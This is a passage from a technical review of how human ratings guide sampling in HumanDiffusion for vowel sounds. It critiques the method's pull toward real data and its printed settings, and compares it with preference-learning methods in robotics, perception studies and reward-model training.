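| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | 67% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 8 times | 1.1% | less than one in a million |

The shares follow from a short calculation. Dividing the pull by $D$ adds $bx/D$ to the score. For this $D$, the added term is the gradient of $9b/D$, so the sampler settles into a distribution proportional to

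$$D(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.09}{D(x)}\right).$$

The second factor is close to 1 where acceptability is high and nearly 0 where it is very low. It reduces the variance in each direction from 9 to 6.4. Even perfect listeners could not correct this, however many ratings they gave, because the pull stays in the gradient.

If the listeners' gradients are zero beyond five units, the pull alone determines how far out the samples go. The next table covers this case, with the further assumption that the network has the exact $D$.

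| Value of $b$ | Variance in each direction | Share beyond five units |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 9.0 | 25% |
| −0.001 | 15.7 | 48% |
| −0.01 | 8.0 | 23% |
| −0.1 | 3.2 | 1% |

With $b=-0.01$, the result happens to be nearly right, because the bias of the pull roughly cancels the missing gradients. No one could find that value without knowing the correct distribution. A tenfold change in either direction gives a very different distribution, and all three look plausible on a plot. Ueda and colleagues don't report their value of $b$ or any test of other values, so a reader can't tell how much of the outer part of their distribution comes from listeners.

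A useful control would be to set the listeners' gradients to zero everywhere and run the sampler with only their absolute marks and the pull. In the worked example with $b=-0.01$, this gives a variance of 11.3, so samples that spread much more widely than the real data are not evidence that the comparisons between perturbed voices contributed anything.

Using the mode of the ratings instead of the mean may make the pull even stronger. At nine units, the pull is 0.09. If a few stray high ratings keep the mean at 0.05, dividing the pull by the mean gives a score of 1.8, but if the mode is 0.005, dividing by the mode gives 18. This might be why preliminary sampling converged with the mode and not with the mean. If so, it converged partly because using the mode gave the assumption more weight.

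### When is the assumption wrong?

Because the algorithm divides the pull by $D$, the pull affects voices that listeners like much less than bad ones. Suppose a second group of natural voices, perhaps children's, lies nine units from the centre and has an acceptability of 1. There the pull adds only 0.09 to the score, and samples that started in the group could stay. But HumanDiffusion starts all its samples among the recorded women's voices. To reach the second group, they would have to cross a gap of unnatural sounds, where $D$ is small and the pull is therefore strongest. The sampler would almost certainly miss these voices, although the method is meant to find unrecorded voices.

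The pull also uses distance from a recording as a measure of how unnatural a sample is. This is a fair approximation on the vowel plane, where acceptability falls roughly with distance from the real voices. It can fail badly for richer material, such as photographs of faces. Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down in 140 face photographs and showed the edited faces both upright and inverted. People found the upright ones far more unnatural. A pull based on pixel distance would correct both equally, because the edit changes the pixels by the same amount in either orientation.

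A learned measure of closeness might do better, and Fukiage's results for image models suggest that it often would. But he also found that removing a cast shadow can lower a model's prediction error even though this makes the scene physically unnatural. Pushing samples towards images that such a model predicts well could therefore remove shadows that belong in the scene.

### Could the marks themselves hold samples in?

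HumanDiffusion needs the pull toward real examples because its sampler follows only the score. It uses the listeners' absolute ratings just to divide the gradient, even though a low rating is itself a reason to keep samples away from a sound.

The Metropolis–Hastings method uses such marks directly. Song and Ermon mention it as a correction for the error that finite steps cause in Langevin dynamics. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a random move from $x$ to $y$ and accepts it with probability

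$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{D(y)}{D(x)}\right).$$

In the worked example, a sample five units out has an acceptability of 0.25. If a proposed move would take it to a place with an acceptability of 0.01, the algorithm accepts the move only 4 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the sample where it is. This acceptance test needs no gradient in the flat region and no assumption about where good voices are. HumanDiffusion's network already predicts $D$, so the test would require no extra ratings.

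If the predicted acceptability stayed at 0.01 everywhere beyond five units, and a boundary kept samples within 20 units, about 22 per cent of them would still end up beyond five units because that area is so large. Without a boundary, the samples would never settle. The sampler would therefore still need one, but a boundary is a weaker assumption than a pull that acts everywhere, and it is easier to report. None of the three speech studies tested this.

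### What did the sampler produce?

After 100,000 steps, Ueda and colleagues measured the samples' variance as 9.2 along one axis and 8.9 along the other, compared with 1 for real voices. The samples spread about three times as far as real voices in each direction and did not collapse.

Ueda and colleagues then had 40 listeners rate 200 samples from this distribution and 200 from the real-data distribution, with 20 samples per listener. The generated samples averaged 69 out of 100 and the real ones 73. The database contains only 199 female speakers, so the "real" samples were probably points drawn from the standard Gaussian, not individual recordings. The test produced 800 ratings, or two per sample. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the four-point difference is a little over two standard errors. The difference may well be real, but its size is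 very uncertain.

The generated voices are far more varied and sound almost as natural, which appears to make this the best result in the three studies, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper. If the samples are roughly Gaussian, about a tenth of them lie more than five units from the centre along the horizontal axis, where Ueda and colleagues attribute the vanished gradient to extremely poor sound quality. If listeners rated that tenth near zero, the other nine tenths would have to average about 77 to produce the reported average, which is higher than the real voices scored.

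The small drop in ratings is also hard to reconcile with the variance. In the worked example, a cloud with a variance of 9 has an average acceptability of 0.50, while the real voices average 0.90. For ratings to drop only from 73 to 69, acceptability would have to fall off much more slowly. If the human-acceptable distribution were still Gaussian, it would need a variance of about 140, and HumanDiffusion would have covered only a small part of it. Even if the generated samples had averaged 60, the distribution would need a variance of about 36.

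One possible explanation is that the gradient vanished because acceptability was flat at a moderate level, not because the sounds were terrible. Another is that listeners in the final test used the scale differently. Ueda and colleagues used MUSHRA, a test in which listeners normally rate several sounds side by side, including a hidden good reference and a deliberately bad anchor. If the anchor was very bad, listeners could have rated all the vowels fairly high even if they were mediocre. The paper does not describe the reference or the anchor.

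The test also doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the pull. Ueda and colleagues could have drawn 200 points from a plain Gaussian with a variance of 9 and had listeners rate those too. If those points had also averaged 69, the listeners' 12,000 ratings would have added little beyond a suitable width.

### Do the printed settings add up?

Two settings in the paper are hard to reconcile with its results. The figures in this table were calculated from the printed settings, not measured by Ueda and colleagues.

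| Printed setting | Taken literally | If the number is really a square |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.0001, 100,000 steps | Noise moves a sample by 0.03 units in each direction, and the variance stays at 1 | Noise alone raises the variance from 1 to 11 |
| Spread of starting points 10 | 12% lie within five units of the centre, and 46% inside the plotted area | 68% lie within five units, and 99% inside the plotted area |

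The step size can't be right as stated, because a movement of 0.03 units would be invisible on plots whose axes run from −10 to 10. The scores could not add enough movement, because the formula multiplies them by half the squared step size, and these multipliers total only 0.0005 over the whole run. If 0.0001 is the squared step size, the reported variance becomes possible.

The spread of 10 is less clear. The paper calls it a standard deviation, but that would put more than half of the starting points outside the area shown in the gradient plots. If 10 is the variance, nearly all of them would fall inside it. Listeners would then have spent most of their time on voices they could judge, so the experiment would have wasted much less effort than a standard deviation of 10 implies. A variance of 10 would also change the comparison with denoising score matching, whose target would then correspond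 to $b=-0.1$. Printing a squared value instead of its square root would explain both oddities, but this is only a guess.

Ueda and colleagues write that the distribution converged after 10,000 iterations. Even with the squared step, noise alone could have raised the variance only to 2 by then, far short of the final 9. They may have meant 100,000 iterations, or the step may have been larger than under either reading. Searches found no corrected version of the paper, and its HTML edition has the same settings.

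If the squared step is right, the variance may still have been growing when the run ended. A random walk that ignored the ratings would reach the reported variance of 9.2 after about 82,000 steps, so the samples had spread almost as far as noise alone could take them. For a Gaussian target, a variance of 9 at the end of the run would mean that the variance would eventually level off at about 27. The paper plots the samples after 50,000 and 100,000 steps but gives the variance only once. A converged sampler would have about the same variance at both points, while the random walk's variance would grow from 6 to 11. Running the sampler for another 100,000 steps would show whether it had converged, without any new ratings.

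## What do other methods that learn from human judgements do about very poor samples?

HumanDiffusion's pull toward real data is one way to deal with samples that nobody can judge. Researchers who train robots, study perception or tune large generative models on human preferences have similar problems. Some let raters decline to answer, and some ask them a different kind of question. Others make sure that raters rarely see a very poor sample.

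### Letting raters decline

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The algorithm trains a network, called a reward function, to score behaviour in agreement with the teacher's choices, and then trains the robot to earn a high score. Early in training, the robot may flail in both clips, so the teacher has no sensible way to choose.

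Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for such algorithms with simulated teachers instead of people. Each teacher knows the true reward $r$ at every moment and departs from perfect judgement in one particular way. The "skip" teacher discards a pair if even the better clip earns too little:

$$\max_{i\in\{0,1\}} \sum_t r(s^i_t, a^i_t) < \delta_{\text{skip}},$$

where $s^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the robot's situation and action at time $t$ in clip $i$. The threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ is 10 per cent of what the robot currently earns, on average, in the length of a clip. An "equal" teacher reports a tie when the two totals differ by less than that amount. A "mistake" teacher reverses one answer in ten, and a "stochastic" teacher chooses partly at random, more so when the totals are close.

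Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well when the teacher answered perfectly, declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, skipping pairs worked better than labelling all of them perfectly, though the size of the advantage appears only in charts. The reason for the advantage is unclear, because in discussing the result they describe the skip teacher as passing over pairs of similar behaviours, which doesn't match their definition of it.

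This argument for giving listeners a skip button is weaker than it looks, because the simulated teacher's threshold moves with the robot's performance. Early in training the robot gets little reward, so the threshold is low and the teacher can still compare many of its poor clips. A listener who skips every pair in which neither sound resembles a voice applies a fixed standard, so a generator that produced only noise would get no answers.

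The simulated teacher could also have ranked the discarded clips perfectly. The experiment therefore suggests that an algorithm can learn without correct answers about bad pairs, but it doesn't measure the benefit of removing random answers. Measuring that would require a teacher that makes more mistakes as both clips get worse, and Lee and colleagues varied only one kind of error at a time.

Wrong answers do harm, so some researchers try to remove them after collecting them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares each answer with the reward network's prediction. If the network gives the first clip a 95 per cent chance of being better and the teacher chose the second, the mismatch is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. The algorithm sets aside answers with a large mismatch and reverses those with a very large one. This works because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise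 individual errors.

If raters answer at random about very poor samples, their answers contain no general pattern to learn. The network would extrapolate from better samples, keep the answers that happened to match its extrapolation, and discard or reverse many of the others. The remaining answers would look consistent, but they would reflect that extrapolation rather than anyone's perception.

Letting listeners decline to judge a pair prevents false answers from being collected, but a declined pair doesn't show how to move a sample out of the poor region. In the worked example, a careful listener would decline almost every pair nine units from the average voice, so the sample would stay where it was.

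An answer of "neither is any good" is still useful. It is an absolute judgement, the kind HumanDiffusion's sampler needed in the outer region, where the score was zero. If most listeners declined to compare sounds in some part of the vowel plane, the sampler could treat that part as out of bounds. B-Pref's skip teacher discards this information, and the speech studies never offered listeners such an answer.

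### What happens to "can't tell" votes?

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, did offer a "can't tell" option, though for a different task. They showed people three generated images and asked which differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Five people answered each question. If at least three chose "can't tell", the researchers dropped that aspect for those images. Otherwise they dropped only the "can't tell" votes and turned the rest into proportions.

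Their published totals imply that about 19 per cent of the votes on the remaining questions were lost in this way. The share was 20 per cent in the training set but only 6 per cent in the test set, so it is a very rough guide to how often people cannot tell. In a separate set, made from the outputs of 17 image-processing algorithms, the share was about 32 per cent. These were judgements of similarity, so people may have declined because the images hardly differed in the named aspect rather than because the images were poor.

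Dropping these votes makes people look surer than they were. If two of five people can't tell and the other three choose the same image, the choice looks unanimous. A study of very poor samples should record how many people declined to choose, since that may be its most informative result.

### Avoiding hopeless pairs in robot training

Robotics researchers also try to prevent such pairs from arising. According to Cheng and colleagues, the algorithm learns little from comparing clips of a robot acting at random, so even elementary progress takes many comparisons. Both RIME and B-Pref therefore start with a period of exploration without a teacher. The robot earns a reward for reaching new situations, based on their distance from one of the nearest situations it has already visited. This makes its behaviour more varied, so a pair is more likely to contain one clip that is clearly better.

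This approach needs no examples of good behaviour, unlike keeping samples near real data. But it wouldn't help HumanGAN by itself, because both sounds in a perturbation pair come from the same sample. Listeners would also have to compare different samples.

### Moving a slider across a whole dimension

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues, 2020) instead changed the task given to participants. The method finds stimuli that people associate with a description, such as the colour of lavender. A participant moves a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus, and stops where it fits the description best. The next participant starts from there and adjusts the next dimension. HumanDiffusion's listeners also used sliders, but only to rate finished sounds.

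The difference between perturbation pairs and sliders matters most for bad samples. In the worked example, a voice nine units to the right of the average voice has an acceptability of 0.011. A perturbation pair around that voice usually gives the listener two versions that are about equally bad. A slider along the horizontal axis passes through the average voice, so the listener only has to recognise a good voice when they hear one.

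Harrison and colleagues assume that each slider position has a fixed utility $\ell$ to the participant, plus random noise, and that the participant picks the position with the highest total. If the noise follows an extreme-value distribution, a common assumption in models of choice, the probability of stopping at a position $z$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma\ell(z)}$, where $\gamma$ is larger for more consistent participants. Drawing one coordinate after another in this way is Gibbs sampling, so the stimuli eventually follow a distribution proportional to $e^{\gamma\ell(z)}$ over the whole space.

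If the utility is $\log D$ and $\gamma$ is 1, this is exactly the human-acceptable distribution, and the method doesn't need to estimate a gradient or a score. In the worked example, one answer would then move the voice to within five units of the centre nine times out of ten. But $\gamma$ depends on the listeners, so the experimenter can't just set it to 1. The variance in each direction would be $9/\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ of 4 would reduce it from 9 to 2.25. Averaging several people's answers also narrows the distribution. The method is therefore better at finding good voices than at measuring how widely they spread.

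Harrison and colleagues compared their sliders with an older method in which participants choose between the current stimulus and a randomly shifted one, and the chosen stimulus becomes the current one for the next step. Participants searched for colours that matched eight words, in chains of 30 steps that began at random colours. 422 people took part, and another 322 rated how well the results matched the words. The slider chains reached higher ratings sooner and produced considerably fewer poor colours. Averaging ten people's settings for each slider reduced the number of poor colours further. The sliders kept their advantage after the researchers allowed for the longer time that slider answers take, and when they tried other sizes of random shift in the older method.

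This is good evidence that sliders work better than local pairs, but the colour experiment had no equivalent of a sound so distorted that listeners can't relate it to a voice. Someone looking at bright green can tell at once that it isn't lavender. A further experiment, on emotion in speech, began with unaltered recordings, so it didn't test such distorted sounds either.

Sliders can also fail when more than one dimension is wrong. A voice nine units to the right and nine units up has an acceptability of about 0.0001, and the best point on its horizontal slider reaches only 0.011. Every voice on that slider sounds terrible, so the listener may stop anywhere. A random starting point in a space with many dimensions will usually have this problem. Sliders would also have trouble with two separate groups of good voices that differed in both coordinates, because no single slider would lead from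 one group to the other.

Harrison and colleagues still managed to use ten dimensions for images of faces. A single pass through the ten sliders, with five people setting each, produced highly rated faces. But the sliders controlled the main directions of variation inside StyleGAN, a network trained on photographs of faces, and went no further than two standard deviations from the average, so participants probably saw a recognisable face throughout. The trained network may have contributed as much to the result as the sliders did, and sliders for the 513 numbers of a spectral envelope would be far less useful.

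### Can comparisons reveal a whole distribution?

Comparisons can also be between points that are far apart. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) draw two points independently from a wide area and ask an expert which is more likely. From many such answers, they recover the density $p$ that the expert has in mind. For voices, $p$ could be the human-acceptable distribution.

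The method starts with the winners of the comparisons. Suppose that the points come uniformly from some region, and that the expert prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability $F(\log p(x)-\log p(x'))$, where $F$ is an increasing function. The density of the winners is then

$$p_w(x) \propto \int F\big(\log p(x)-\log p(x')\big)\,dx'.$$

The integral depends on $x$ only through $p(x)$, and it is larger where $p(x)$ is larger. So $p_w$ rises and falls in the same places as $p$, though usually less steeply, and the two scores point in the same direction:

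$$\nabla\log p(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x).$$

For a logistic $F$ with scale $s$, differentiating the integral gives the factor

$$\tau(x)=s\,\frac{\int \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,dx'}{\int \frac{\rho}{(1+\rho)^2}\,dx'},\qquad \rho=\left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{1/s}.$$

A diffusion model learns the score of the winners, and a second network estimates the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ used in $\tau$. The algorithm then samples by Langevin dynamics with decreasing noise levels.

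The method seems well suited to voices, because two points drawn from a wide area will often include one that is clearly better. The difficulty is that its logarithm implies an expert distinguishes 0.02 from 0.01 as easily as 0.8 from 0.4. The next table applies this assumption to the worked example, with the noise level that Mikkola and colleagues use for their simulated experts. The two voices lie one unit on either side of the given distance, and the listener with a constant error is the one from the earlier gradient calculation.

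| Distance from centre | Acceptability of the two voices | Constant error: picks the better voice | Logarithmic utility: picks the better voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 and 0.41 | 78% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.25 and 0.07 | 64% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.029 and 0.004 | 52% | 93% |

The method assumes that the expert judges better as both voices get worse, but Ueda and colleagues report the opposite about their listeners. The published tests could not reveal this mismatch because no people took part. All but one of the experts were simulations that followed the assumption exactly, and the other was a language model that answered 220 questions about what houses in California are like. The method also requires the noise level of the answers to be known in advance.

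Pairs of poor points were a problem even with these ideal experts. In up to four dimensions, Mikkola and colleagues drew points uniformly and used 1,000 comparisons per dimension. Their method had at most half the error of an earlier method on the main measure. They write that in higher dimensions, uniform draws would so often put both points in low-density regions that learning the density well would be impossible.

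If the good region covers half of every axis, both points miss it 56 per cent of the time in two dimensions and 99.8 per cent of the time in ten. For the harder problems, Mikkola and colleagues therefore drew points from a distribution centred on the target, with three times the target's variance. Even then, the error in 16 dimensions fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. Sampling this way requires already knowing much of the answer, as does choosing HumanGAN's starting parameters from a map of acceptability. With voices, recordings could at least provide the centre.

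### Showing people only samples from a trained model

Several of these methods work best when a trained model limits what people see. In Tang and colleagues' ranking method, too, a trained image model makes every picture that people rank. Even an unwanted picture is therefore likely to be recognisable, so people can say how it differs from what they want.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence on such a safeguard in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. To make images of handwritten digits that different people would read differently, they looked for images that one neural network classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. Earlier methods of this kind often produced images so noisy that people could not recognise them, which led to "nearly random classification results". The paper supports this with example images, not measured rates.

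Wei and colleagues instead used a diffusion model trained on real handwritten digits. After each denoising step, the algorithm adjusts the image slightly to bring the two networks' outputs closer to their targets. The diffusion model keeps the image close to a plausible digit, while these adjustments make it ambiguous.

After screening, 246 people gave about 117,000 answers for almost 20,000 images, roughly six per image. For close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits. If people had picked from the ten digits at random, this would have happened for about one image in 600. People disagreed about more than half of the images, but much of the disagreement followed a pattern. A network tuned to one person's earlier answers predicted that person's choices about five percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group.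 Ambiguous images are therefore still useful for training, unlike unrecognisable ones.

The diffusion model was not solely responsible for this improvement. In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues had asked other people whether each of about 20,000 synthetic images was a digit at all. They trained a network to predict the share who would say yes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers. They used this network to help steer the generation and removed images whose predicted share was below half. Without a comparison that adds only the diffusion model, nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

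The yes-or-no question may be the most useful idea here for the speech studies. It asks for an absolute judgement, which people can make even about an image far from any real digit. According to the printed formula, the network steers an image only if fewer than about 29 per cent of people would call it a digit. Unlike HumanDiffusion's pull, it has no effect on images above that threshold. A similar threshold for recognisable vowels would be based on people's answers rather than on distance from a recording.

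A trained model also reproduces the gaps in its data. Harrison and colleagues found that biases in StyleGAN's training photographs carried over to the faces in their study, and may partly explain why so many of those faces were white. A model trained on 199 women's voices might make every perturbation pair easy to judge but never produce the unrecorded voices that HumanGAN was meant to find. Fukiage's results for image models are more encouraging, but nobody has measured this for voices.

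### Penalising distance from a competent model

Preference training of language, image and speech models usually begins with a model that already produces competent output. The training then raises a reward $R$, learned from people's preferences, while penalising distance from the starting model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[R(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

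The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

so training makes a sample more or less common according to its reward, but can't create a sample that the starting model would never produce.

The formula handles very poor samples well. If raters give them all the same low mark, $R$ is constant there, and the samples keep their relative frequencies from the starting model. In HumanDiffusion without the pull, constant marks led to a random walk. If the starting model matches the real voices in the worked example, only about four samples in a million lie more than five units from the centre, and a constant low reward there can only reduce that share.

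The penalty is a serious drawback if the aim is to go beyond the data. With $R=\log D$ and $\beta=1$, the solution is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)D(x)$. Its variance in each direction is 0.9, compared with 1 for the real voices and 9 for the human-acceptable distribution. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ doesn't help, because it makes the average voice more acceptable but reduces the variance to 0.47.

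Replacing $p_{\text{ref}}$ with a flat distribution turns the penalty into the reward for entropy that HumanGAN's objective lacks, and with $\beta=1$ the solution is HumanDiffusion's target. The two approaches can therefore have the same objective apart from the distribution they fall back on where the ratings give no information. Ordinary preference training falls back on a competent model, which is safe but limits the range of voices. A flat distribution allows the full range of acceptable voices but gives no protection when the ratings fail.

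### Is the rater wrong, or the reward model?

The penalty also protects against a reward model that extrapolates badly. The reward model learns from people's judgements of ordinary outputs, so its scores for very unusual ones may be arbitrary, and training will favour any outputs that it scores too highly. If a person can see that such an output is terrible, as they might immediately, collecting judgements of the new outputs would correct the reward model. More judgements don't help much if people cannot tell the outputs apart.

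The penalty can withstand larger reward errors when $\beta$ is larger. In the voice example, suppose the reward model gives everything beyond five units the same mistakenly high score. Initially, four samples in a million fall in that region, but they will make up half of the output if their reward exceeds that of the other voices by $12.5\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the difference has to be 1.25, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. With $\beta=0.05$, a difference of 0.63 is enough. A reward without an upper limit could overcome the penalty at either value of $\beta$.

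*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models are wrong about ordinary synthetic speech. It collected people's preferences on 99,000 pairs of clips and used 1,000 of those pairs, on which all annotators had preferred the same clip, as a test set. A conventional reward model trained on the data agreed with people on 72.7 per cent of the test pairs, and one that reasons in words before answering agreed on 77.2 per cent. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed on 69.1 per cent.

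People could judge these clips, but the reward models often failed on them, even though the clips were of the same kind as the training data. In such cases, a better reward model would help more than better raters.

### Do raters still face two terrible samples?

The clips in SpeechJudge came from six advanced systems that imitate a voice from a short recording, so most were presumably far better than HumanDiffusion's outer vowels. People still often disagreed about which clip in a pair sounded more natural. Two trained annotators judged each pair, and a third joined them if they disagreed. The annotators agreed fully on 51.5 per cent of the pairs, and on another 17.2 per cent the only disagreement was between a tie and a preference. Two annotators choosing at random among the first clip, the second clip and a tie would agree on a third of the pairs. Agreement was lower when the systems imitated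 emotional, accented or otherwise expressive speech, where people may have different ideas of what sounds natural.

This suggests that the difficult pairs now often contain two good samples. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study also often disagreed about reports from the two best systems. More ratings are likely to help in such cases, because the samples are recognisable and people have reasons for preferring one, even if the reasons differ.

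Some recent methods don't ask people to rank bad samples. In HERO, the evaluator picks out the good images and the best one, so the order of the bad images doesn't matter. This works only if the starting model produces some good images. Otherwise the evaluator has none to pick and, like a teacher who skips every pair in a comparison task, provides no training signal.

Nobody seems to have measured how often raters in current preference training compare two very poor samples, whether of speech, images or text. Zhang and colleagues break their agreement figures down by the style of the imitated recording, not by the quality of the two clips. Their annotators also marked whether each clip read its text correctly, so counting the pairs in which both clips failed would give a first estimate, although a clip can sound natural and still get a word wrong. The problem is more likely to persist in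 robot training that starts from random behaviour, but there is no count there either. Lee and colleagues plot how often their "equal" teacher reported a tie, but not how often their "skip" teacher declined to choose.
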